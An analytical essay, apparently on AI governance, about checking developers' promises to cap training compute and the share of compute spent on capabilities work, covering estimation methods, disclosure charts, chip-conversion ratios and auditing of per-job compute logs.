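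A count of models gives a small model the same weight as a large one. Anthropic's recent family includes, from smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If the three smaller models each took less than 10^26 FLOP, then "most" of the family did, whatever Fable 5.2 took. The mention of models that pushed the frontier narrows this only a little, because a model can be the best available at release and be overtaken by a much larger one two months later. Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably fall below 10^26 FLOP, and possibly Opus 5.0 does too. Nesov also thinks the Mythos and Fable models may well exceed that figure and Opus 5.5 probably does.

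The word "released" also excludes internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two announcements, describes three unreleased internal models on Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. Kaplan confirmed that the one with the lowest loss is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally. It is also unclear which models count as released. Faisal calls Mythos Preview an unreleased system, whereas 机器之心 lists it among the published models, separately from the three internal ones.

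Compute totals also depend on whether they include training inherited from other models. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. If so, its total depends on whether Anthropic started counting from random weights or from Fable 5.0. He also guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. In that case, Mythos 5's pretraining contributed to Opus 4.8 but would normally be left out of its total.

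The invented figures below show the range of amounts that Kaplan's statement allows, supposing that Anthropic released ten models in 2026. His statement would be true in every row.

| Hypothetical facts | Largest run | Promise A |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models, and every internal one, took less than 10^26 FLOP | 9×10^25 | Kept |
| Seven took less than 10^26, and the three largest took 3×10^26 each | 3×10^26 | Broken |
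| All ten took less than 10^26, but an unreleased model took 10^27 | 10^27 | Broken |
| Each added 6×10^25 to a base model of 1.8×10^26, and the company counted only the addition | 6×10^25, or 2.4×10^26 with the base | Broken only if linked runs count together |

The statement also omits the number format. This doesn't affect promise A, which limits operations, but a rival would need to know the format to match the figure to Anthropic's hardware.

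Anthropic also had a reason to want a low number. Kaplan used the figure to argue that total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and that argument is more persuasive if capable models took little compute. This is no reason to suspect a false statement, since the company's shares trade publicly, its staff know the real totals, and outside evaluators now work in its offices. But a company can truthfully lower the number by choosing which models to include and which operations to count, and these choices account for most of the difference here.

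An earlier disclosure by Anthropic was narrower and more useful. In February 2025 the writer Ethan Mollick published an article that treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of very large models, and Anthropic contacted him to correct this. According to his note, reproduced in Willison (2025), the company said that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

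Because Anthropic named the model and gave a cost, an outsider can estimate its compute. An H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4×10^18 FLOP an hour. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. If the cost was between $20 million and $50 million, the hourly price between $1.50 and $3, and utilisation between 20% and 60%, the total could be anywhere from 5×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP. That whole range is well below promise A's limit, so even the vague cost figure is enough to show that this one model stayed within it.

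### Charts of compute by model

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its presenters showed a bar chart of the pretraining and RL compute used for successive Grok models. In the chart, Grok 3 had about ten times the pretraining compute of Grok 2. Grok 4 had the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and about ten times its RL compute, which made Grok 4's RL and pretraining bars equally tall.

The chart was an unusually early sign that a developer was using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it had no absolute scale. If Grok 2's pretraining is one unit, Grok 3's is ten, and Grok 4's total is 20, with ten for pretraining and ten for RL. The chart would look the same whether a unit was 5×10^24 FLOP, in which case Grok 4 took 10^26 FLOP and would have kept promise A, or 2×10^25 FLOP, in which case it took 4×10^26 and would have broken it.

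Ratios are also easy to combine incorrectly. Musk told the audience that training had grown by a factor of ten with each generation, so that Grok 4 had 100 times as much as Grok 2. But the factors apply to different stages, and multiplying them gives five times the total in the chart. The comparison between stages also depends on whether the bars stood for operations or chip time. Generating attempts tends to leave chips partly idle, so equal chip time would mean fewer operations in RL than in pretraining.

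Sixteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a chart of pretraining loss over time, with a point for every major model back to 2023 or earlier. Faisal notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The charts are detailed records of individual models, but a checker cannot read from them how many operations were used to train each model.

A chart that groups models and reports only the average for each group can hide a breach that the maximum would reveal, even when the axis has numbers on it. Suppose a developer reports an average for its "large" class, which contains two models of 5×10^25 FLOP and one of 3.5×10^26. The average is 1.5×10^26, which is under promise A's limit, although one run exceeded that limit by 75%.

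Product names are also an unreliable guide to compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than its predecessor. GPT-5 broke this pattern, which would have put its pretraining at about 10^27 FLOP. Within a family, a higher version number may not mean more compute. Nesov thinks it possible that Opus 5.0 took less compute than Opus 4.8.

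Release dates cause a different problem for promise A, which applies from an agreed day. A model that finished training before that day but was released afterwards would look like a breach on a chart sorted by release date. A model trained while the promise was in force but kept inside the company would be missing from the chart.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known misreading of a training total concerns DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, published in December 2024, states that the model's official training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market. It puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and says this excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data.

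A month later, after DeepSeek released R1, many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025. But those billions paid for data centres, staff, failed experiments and service to customers, while DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training of one model, at an assumed rental price for the chips. The comparable figure for Anthropic was the few tens of millions of dollars it reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On that comparison, DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, which is impressive but much less than a thousandfold difference.

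Readers could misread Kaplan's figure in the same way. On the assumptions used above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A reader comparing the two numbers might conclude that Anthropic needs very little of its compute, but Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. According to 机器之心's account of his reasoning, developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, even if the total for any one run stays modest.

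DeepSeek's report gave someone checking promise A far better evidence than a sentence about most of a company's models. It disclosed 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. The model formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in the reported chip-hours, so the figures imply utilisation of 35%, which is normal. Measured against the 8-bit speed, which applied to most of the work, utilisation is about 17%. All the inputs came from DeepSeek, but a company that wanted to understate its compute would have had to falsify several of them consistently.

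### How outsiders estimate a model's compute

Epoch AI maintains the main public database of training compute. When a developer discloses parameters and tokens, or chips and time, Epoch's researchers apply the corresponding counting method described earlier. For most leading models, they have neither pair of numbers and must rely on indirect evidence. They can convert a stated cost to chip-hours, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They can also use a remark about cluster size and the time since the previous model to set a rough limit on chips and days.

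Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. They take models whose compute is known, find how scores rise with compute, and use that relationship to infer the new model's compute. This method's weakness is that it assumes the new model used its compute about as efficiently as the reference models did. If better techniques cut the compute needed for a given score to a third each year, an estimate based on year-old reference models will be three times too high. RL that raises scores with little compute has a similar effect. Both errors push estimates upwards, which fits Kaplan's complaint.

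Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. It expects estimates for the best documented models to be within about a factor of three of the truth, and the most speculative ones to be within about a factor of 30. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026) warns that the estimates "can be off by a factor of 30 or more". If a speculative estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between about 3×10^24 and 3×10^27. DeepSeek-V3 is at the bottom of that range, and the top is fifteen times promise A's limit.

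Many models have no compute estimate. Our World in Data charts the compute used to train notable AI models since 1950, based on Epoch's data. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the models are missing from this chart because researchers could not produce even a rough figure, and that the missing models are mostly frontier models. A second chart shows the leading model at each point in time. No company has directly reported the compute of any model on that chart, and almost none of its models from the last year have an estimate.

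Bachler and his co-authors want companies to publish the training compute of every model because they want to know what drives AI progress. If it comes mainly from more compute, shortages of chips, electricity and building permits could slow it down. Those shortages would not slow progress that comes mainly from better methods, which they call know-how, and governments may then have little time to react. They argue that companies can easily meet the request because they already have the numbers, and Ritchie thinks a company could release them by the end of the day.

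Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that the published figures would be inconsistent because companies count operations in different ways. These differences can change a total severalfold. But an inconsistent figure with a note on what it includes would still be much better than an error of up to thirtyfold or no figure at all. The objection is stronger when the figures are used to check a cap, because a developer near the limit could choose a counting method that puts it below.

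The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the index found that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM was not competing to build the most capable model and had less to lose. The index gives credit for publishing information without testing whether it is true, so a high score doesn't verify a developer's claims.

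### Anthropic's statement as a test of the estimators

Outsiders seldom learn how accurate an estimate was. Kaplan's statement partially checks the estimates for 2026, although he did not identify any particular one as too high. It mainly tests less formal estimates, such as Nesov's, because Epoch had hardly any figures for the year's leading models.

To reach his original guess of 3×10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, Nesov started from the price of using them and an assumption about Anthropic's profit margin, which together give the cost of running them. Running cost depends largely on the number of active parameters, *N*, and on how efficiently the chips work. He then assumed that Anthropic would train a model of that size on the amount of text that makes best use of its compute, expressed as a ratio *r* of tokens to active parameters. Since the number of tokens is *r* × *N*, the formula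 for training compute becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × *r* × *N*²

His original values were 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which give 6 × 120 × (650 billion)² ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP. After the announcement he lowered them to about 450 billion and 60, which give 7.3×10^25 FLOP. The smaller model cuts the total by about half because the parameter count is squared, and the lower token ratio halves it again.

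A smaller model should also be cheaper to run. At the same price, Anthropic's profit margin would look too high, so Nesov lowered his assumed chip utilisation from 60–70% to about 40%. When he switched from assuming 8-bit training to 16-bit, he also cut the assumed hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. At 40% utilisation, both versions imply a run of about twelve weeks, so the new account is as plausible as the old one.

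Other accounts are plausible. A model with 320 billion active parameters and the original ratio of 120 tokens per parameter would also come to about 7.3×10^25 FLOP, as would one with the original 650 billion parameters and only 29 tokens per parameter. The single new fact, that the total was below 10^26, isn't enough to determine the size of the model, the amount of text and the number format together. Nesov presented his revision as a guess, and it is best read as one of several combinations that fit.

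If the Opus 4 models are among those below 10^26 FLOP, the original estimate was at least three times too high. An error that large is within the usual margin for models with little documentation. It would still matter for promise A, because the estimate was above the limit and the true total would be below it. A rival who relied on the estimate would have accused Anthropic of a breach that had not happened.

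DeepSeek provides a similar test with better data. The outside studies discussed earlier estimated that R1's post-training used about a fifth as much compute as its base model, DeepSeek-V3. In a 2025 *Nature* article, DeepSeek reported that R1's training took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. That is about 5% of the chip-hours used for V3. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 5.2×10^23 FLOP in that time, less than the 6.6×10^23 FLOP that a fifth of V3's compute would require. The outside estimates again seem to have been too high, here by a factor of about four.

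If outside estimators made independent mistakes, some estimates would be too high and others too low. Mistakes in the same direction suggest a shared assumption, perhaps that developers use new methods less efficiently than they actually do. Averaging the estimates would not remove such an error.

Estimators can correct an estimate by adjusting its assumptions to match what developers announce. Nesov did this within a day, which was sensible for someone who wants the most accurate figure. But once an estimate has been fitted to a company's statement, its agreement with that statement is no longer evidence that the statement is true. For a rival checking Anthropic's declarations, estimates are more useful if they were recorded before an announcement or draw on evidence the company doesn't supply.

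### Buildings, chips and spending

Satellite images are one source of such evidence. Analysts identify a data centre, measure its cooling equipment, and use that to estimate how much power the site can use and therefore how many chips it can hold. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with one gigawatt of power could run roughly 700,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach promise A's limit in a little over eight days.

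An image can show that a company lacks the capacity for a large run. To reach the limit within 90 days, a developer would need about 64,000 H100s and 90 megawatts of power. A company with 5,000 chips could perform only about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in that time, so a rival could rule it out without seeing its records. But this works only for companies too small to be a concern. For the leading developers, images would confirm that they could break promise A many times over, but not whether they had, because a building looks much the same whether its chips are training one model or answering customers' questions.

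Records of chip sales have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The 64,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the limit are about 0.3% of that total, which is less than the total's likely error.

Ownership also does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers rent most of their computing power, while others, such as Google DeepMind, receive a share of their parent company's. Anthropic rents some capacity from Google, so a count of Google's chips would include some that train Anthropic's models. Epoch tries to separate these uses, but describes its figures for individual developers as "more tentative than our standard data work".

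Spending gives an upper bound that is easier to trust, especially when it comes from audited accounts, but the bound is very loose. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at promise A's limit costs about $280 million. The nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter would pay for about 36 such runs. You's figure for Anthropic's spending in all of 2023, $433 million, would have paid for only one, and only if Anthropic had done little else.

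### Using these figures to check promise A

None of these bounds is tight enough for a leading developer, so a rival would have to rely on estimates for individual models. How useful those estimates are depends on their error and on how close the model's compute is to the limit. The table assumes that Epoch's error factors are 90% ranges, that errors are equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, and that the rival has no other evidence.

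| Error factor | Chance that a run estimated at 10^26 FLOP is below the limit | Chance that a run estimated at 1.5×10^27 FLOP is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | more than 99% |
| 10 | 69% | 93% |
| 30 | 63% | 84% |

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer was better off slowing only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival was slowing too. An estimate that the rival used half the permitted compute meets that standard comfortably if it is accurate to within a factor of three, barely if the factor is ten, and not at all if it is 30. The promise also covers every run, so if a developer had five models, each with an independent 85% chance of being below the limit, there would be only a 44% chance that all five were below it. Errors shared across the estimates would make that chance higher, but nobody knows by how much.

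Outside estimates are better at detecting a large breach. The 1.5×10^27 in the table is Nesov's guess for the pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. Before the announcement, he expected 6×10^27, in 8-bit. If the figure in the table is roughly right, the run would be more than seven times the limit. With a margin that large, a rival would have good reason to object even if the estimate was poor.

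A developer might have little need for such a large run. Nesov thinks that techniques introduced in 2026 may give about three times as much benefit per operation. On that assumption, if Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, an equally capable model would now take 10^26, and Anthropic could build it without breaking promise A. According to 机器之心, Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer with no limit on the speed of its internal research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Accurate compute figures for every model could then prove that the company had kept promise A even while it was developing AI as fast as it could.

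Anthropic could make its disclosure more useful without revealing much that it keeps secret. It could state the size of its largest training run since a given date, whether or not it had released the model, and include RL and all earlier training of the same weights. That would be a definite claim about promise A, which an evaluator inside the company could check. Outsiders without such access depend heavily on a model's price, speed and test scores, which become available only when customers can use the model. Anthropic has paused the general release of its new advanced models, so outsiders may have no basis for estimating the compute used in the runs that matter most.

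## Reports of how a company divides its computing power

Even an accurate compute total for every model would leave out much of the work that makes models better. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, most of its chips must be used for other work, such as running experiments, generating synthetic data and running AI agents that write the company's code. An allocation report covers that work by stating what share of a company's computing power went to each kind of activity in a given period.

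Checking promise B, which lets a company use no more than 30% of its computing power to make models more capable, requires a report of how that power is divided. The company has to decide what each job was for, rather than which model each operation belongs to. This removes the cause of many disputes over training totals, but a job's purpose is often less clear than the model it belongs to.

### Estimates from company spending

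*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power that year, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development (R&D) and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the R&D money paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. The estimate is rough because it combines press reports of OpenAI's spending with Epoch's guesses about what the final runs cost. If it is roughly right, a limit on the size of final runs, such as promise A, would not affect most of a developer's research.

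Epoch AI used a press report of training costs to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and used the company's revenue and profit margin to estimate that it spent $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. By these estimates, R&D made up about 60% of the two combined. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, published in October 2026, is a better source. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D, and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Its R&D compute spending in those six months was therefore more than $4.45 billion, which exceeds Epoch's estimate for all of 2025.

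Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, since two companies can pay very different prices for an hour on the same chip. The R&D category also combines safety research with capabilities research. If a company's accounts showed that R&D used 25% of its computing power, a rival could conclude that the company had kept promise B however it divided the research. If R&D used more than half, the rival could not tell from the accounts whether the company had kept the promise.

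### Anthropic's snapshot of one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company discussed two ways to use allocation figures to pace AI development: reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

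EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. Safety's share of the company's total compute was smaller, about 3.6% if R&D took 60% of the total, as in Epoch's spending estimate for 2025. R&D that Anthropic did not class as safety would then have taken 56.4%. Some of that may have been product work that does not make models more capable, but nearly half of it would have to be such work for Anthropic to have been within promise B's limit. Anthropic may already be keeping promise A without trying, but it would probably have to change its plans to keep promise B.

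Two published accounts disagree about what another figure, 12%, measures, although neither writer had any reason to mislead. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research used 12% of the company's AI R&D compute. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the same short report, gives 12% as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. If EconoTimes is right, an agreement to limit AI research agents to 10% of R&D compute would have required a small cut, but if Park is right, the figure would not show how much compute the agents used.

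Anthropic separately measures AI's part in its research on a scale of automation. Park reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none entirely on its own. These figures are shares of tasks and cannot substitute for shares of compute, because an agent that leads a hundred small jobs may use fewer chips than a person who starts one large job.

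According to Park, to check the compute figures, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions alongside them, and would need to rerun its classifier (the program that assigns each job to a category) on a random sample of jobs. Rerunning the classifier would show whether Anthropic had reported its output honestly. But a classifier that consistently put capabilities work under safety would make the same mistake again, so someone would also have to read some of the jobs and judge them independently.

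A single week is also a short period to measure, because AI training uses compute unevenly. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety and 50 for one large training run. When the run ends and its chips move to serving customers, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 12%, even though the amount of safety research has not increased. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and a rival would need a series of reports to distinguish that shift from the end of a training run.

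### A log of every job

The most detailed proposal for regular reports came from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They published it on 17 November with the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and call the reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Each company would build a database of all the computing power it uses, measured in chip-hours, with an entry for every job. The entries record the type of chip and the time window, plus other details that depend on the kind of work:

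| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the material goes into training |
| Running models for staff | The internal access key | The same details, plus any AI research jobs the model launched |
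| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the jobs it monitors |

The first entry in the proposal's illustration is an R&D job that an employee called mchen ran on Nvidia GB200 chips. The job used 96,000 chip-hours to run a training script on a collection of web text.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. If an employee asks an agent to find a better training method and the agent launches 200 experiments, each experiment might look minor on its own. The links let a reviewer trace all 200 back to one request and classify them together.

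Some customers have contracts that forbid the company to keep their text. For these customers, the log would contain the model and the number of tokens but no transcript, so an auditor could see how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

### Different chips on one scale

A large developer uses several kinds of chip, which do different amounts of work per hour. Dean and Larsen would convert everything to H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI does the same in its estimates of how much computing power OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division each use, so outsiders can compare a company's declared total with Epoch's estimate.

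It is hard to decide what counts as "the work". Amazon's Trainium2 chip performs about two-thirds as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but reads its memory almost nine-tenths as fast. Calculation speed matters more in pretraining, while memory speed often matters more when a model generates text. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for capabilities work and 300,000 Trainium2 chips to serve customers. If it converts by calculation speed, the Trainium2 chips count as about 202,000 H100s, and capabilities work takes 33% of the total. If it converts by memory speed, they count as about 260,000, and the share is 28%. Whether the company has kept promise B therefore depends on which conversion it uses.

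Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would let a rival redo the calculation with different ones. Parties to a commitment would do better to agree on the ratios beforehand, because otherwise each company has a reason to prefer ratios that suit its own mix of chips.

Developers also have to agree on whose chips belong in the total. Cloud companies sell access to some developers' models and use their own machines to run them. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether that computing power counts as the developer's, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for it differently. If a developer uses 34 of its own 100 units for capabilities, adding 20 units that a cloud partner uses to serve the developer's models lowers the capabilities share from 34% to 28%.

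Idle chips raise the same problem. Dean and Larsen put them in a separate category, which covers spares kept ready for failures, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. In both of their example reports, idle chips are 7% of the total, so a capabilities share of 20% is about 21.5% of the working chips. The difference grows when a company has just opened a data centre. A developer with a quarter of its chips idle could report 27% for capabilities while using 36% of its working chips for them. Promise B doesn't currently specify which figure counts.

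### Sorting work into capabilities and everything else

After converting the hours to a common scale, the company classifies each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these.

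They give two invented reports, one for a company that is not pacing itself and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Category | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the material later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
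| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 1% in the right-hand column is the difference between the 20% they give for capabilities overall and the 19% for capabilities R&D. In the left-hand column, non-capabilities research is 4 of the 68 points for all R&D, or about 6%, the same proportion Anthropic reported for safety in July. The unpaced example therefore looks realistic, at least for Anthropic, though Anthropic may use different definitions.

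A change of category could matter most for internal inference, meaning models run within the company. It includes testing models, staff use of coding agents, and generating attempts for RL, and Dean and Larsen divide it between capabilities and safety according to its purpose. Suppose a company reports 20% for capabilities and lists another 12% as internal inference. If an auditor finds that the 12% was coding agents working on the next model and RL attempts for training it, the capabilities share is 32%, and the company has broken promise B. A real discrepancy could easily be that large. In the invented model discussed earlier, generating RL attempts took 47% of the chip time, so a company that left generation out of its capabilities total would omit a major part of training.

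Customer use can also become capabilities work if a company saves its model's answers, together with signs of which ones customers liked, and trains the next model on them. Dean and Larsen would count only the share of customer compute that produced the training material. If a company uses 26% of its compute for capabilities R&D and 60% for customers, and trains on a tenth of the customer material, its capabilities share rises by 6 points to 32%. The company may answer a question in June and decide to train on it in September, after the June report is out, so the scheme would need a rule for correcting earlier reports. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a forerunner of the scheme, instead proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data and not to buy AI-generated data from others.

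### Safety research that also improves models

Much safety work has some effect on capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, all of that training is capabilities work. If a company uses 25% of its compute for ordinary capabilities research and 8% for this kind of safety training, its capabilities share is 33% and it has to cut one or the other. It might well cut the safety training, since the ordinary capabilities research earns more money.

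Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept this drawback. They think restricting the work a good definition covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does. They exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work and product development, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would drop some exemptions if these prove too hard to judge.

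The August proposal from AI Futures Project avoids having to classify work as safety research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research with the published share would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid working with the company's real models and methods for fear of revealing them. To limit the damage if the plan failed, the proposal would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it only if the work advanced safety more than capabilities.

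An economic model suggests that this overlap matters for more than reporting. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and compares taking extra compute for safety from each of the other two. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves customers with worse models for longer. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research. In the model, committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside,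 unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody can yet test them. But the model shows why a rising safety share is poor evidence of a slowdown. A company that moves 7 percentage points of its compute from serving customers to safety leaves its capabilities research unchanged, and if some of the new safety work improves its AI models, its capabilities may even advance faster.

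### How sharp the line has to be

Dean and Larsen concede that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with the internal computing power it has excluded.

This reply is mostly convincing for a large cut in capabilities work. In their example with pacing, the excluded research is 11% of all compute. When AI Futures Project modelled its August plan, it assumed that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. If a fifth of the excluded research likewise counts as capabilities work, the effective capabilities share is about 22% instead of 20%. If all of it were really capabilities research, the share would be 31%. Both are far below the 66% in the example without pacing, so a rival could be confident that the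 company had cut back without settling every doubtful case.

The reply is much weaker when a company's reported share is near a fixed limit. A company that reports 28% is within promise B, but counting another 3 percentage points of doubtful work would put it over the limit. The parties would have to resolve those cases, and a strict definition only helps if both apply it the same way.

Adding up shares also treats every hour of research as equally valuable, although a little compute can sometimes achieve a lot, as in Tülu's training. A small project in an excluded category could find a method that improves every later model. The limit would still restrain the company, because it would usually need larger runs to benefit from the method, and those would count as capabilities work. But to know that an excluded category can't produce large gains, an auditor has to judge what its research is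 likely to achieve. Dean and Larsen's condition therefore requires much the same judgement that a crisp definition would have made easier. The condition is easiest to satisfy for misuse classifiers and for customer service that never goes into training, because that work is routine, and hardest for research.

### What companies would publish every two weeks

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. That would be fast enough to matter when leads last only a few months. Each report would contain:

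- the estimated allocation and the chip-conversion ratios behind it;
- an account of how the company made the estimate and how the auditor checked it;
- possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate;
- descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.

The random sample is a useful check on misclassified work. If capabilities projects make up a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category, and the 30 draws are independent, a given report has about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If they make up a twentieth, the chance is about 79% for one report, and the cumulative chance rises with each further report while the work continues. These figures assume that readers can recognise a capabilities project from the company's own description of it.

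Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, then move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They expect the threat of penalties to make companies check themselves more carefully, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

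### What an auditor has to establish

A third-party auditor would then verify each report. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor has to confirm both that the computing power it can see is allocated as the company declared and that the company isn't using computing power the auditor can't see.

An auditor can use the log to check the reported allocation by comparing each job's label with its code, data and transcripts, and by following the links from one job to the next. AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors access like that of a privileged employee, which is close to the role Anthropic has planned for its embedded evaluators. The project also thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh.

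To look for missing computing power, the auditor needs to compare the log with an inventory of chips. A fleet equal to a million H100s provides 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 312 million, the remaining 24 million, about 7%, should be idle time. Unlogged jobs would leave the same gap, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the chips were idle. Lifland believes that nearly every plan for pacing depends on checking both inventory and allocation, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

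### The estimate of 6% error

Dean and Larsen do not think that logging, classification and an ordinary audit would be enough, because a company under pressure from competitors would have strong reasons to make its report look better. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if people at the company were actively trying to defeat the checks.

The 6% figure is a forecast for a system that no company has built. It assumes that companies adopt the additional measures and that these withstand determined insiders, which only a trial could show. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because the situation is urgent and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

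The estimate's usefulness also depends on whether the 6% means 6 percentage points of all computing power or 6% of the reported figure. If it means percentage points, a company that reports 27% could really be using as much as 33%, and it would have to report 24% or less for a rival to be sure that it had kept promise B. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share could be at most about 28.6%, which is within the limit. Under the stricter 15% cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, an error of 6 points would equal two-fifths of the permitted amount.

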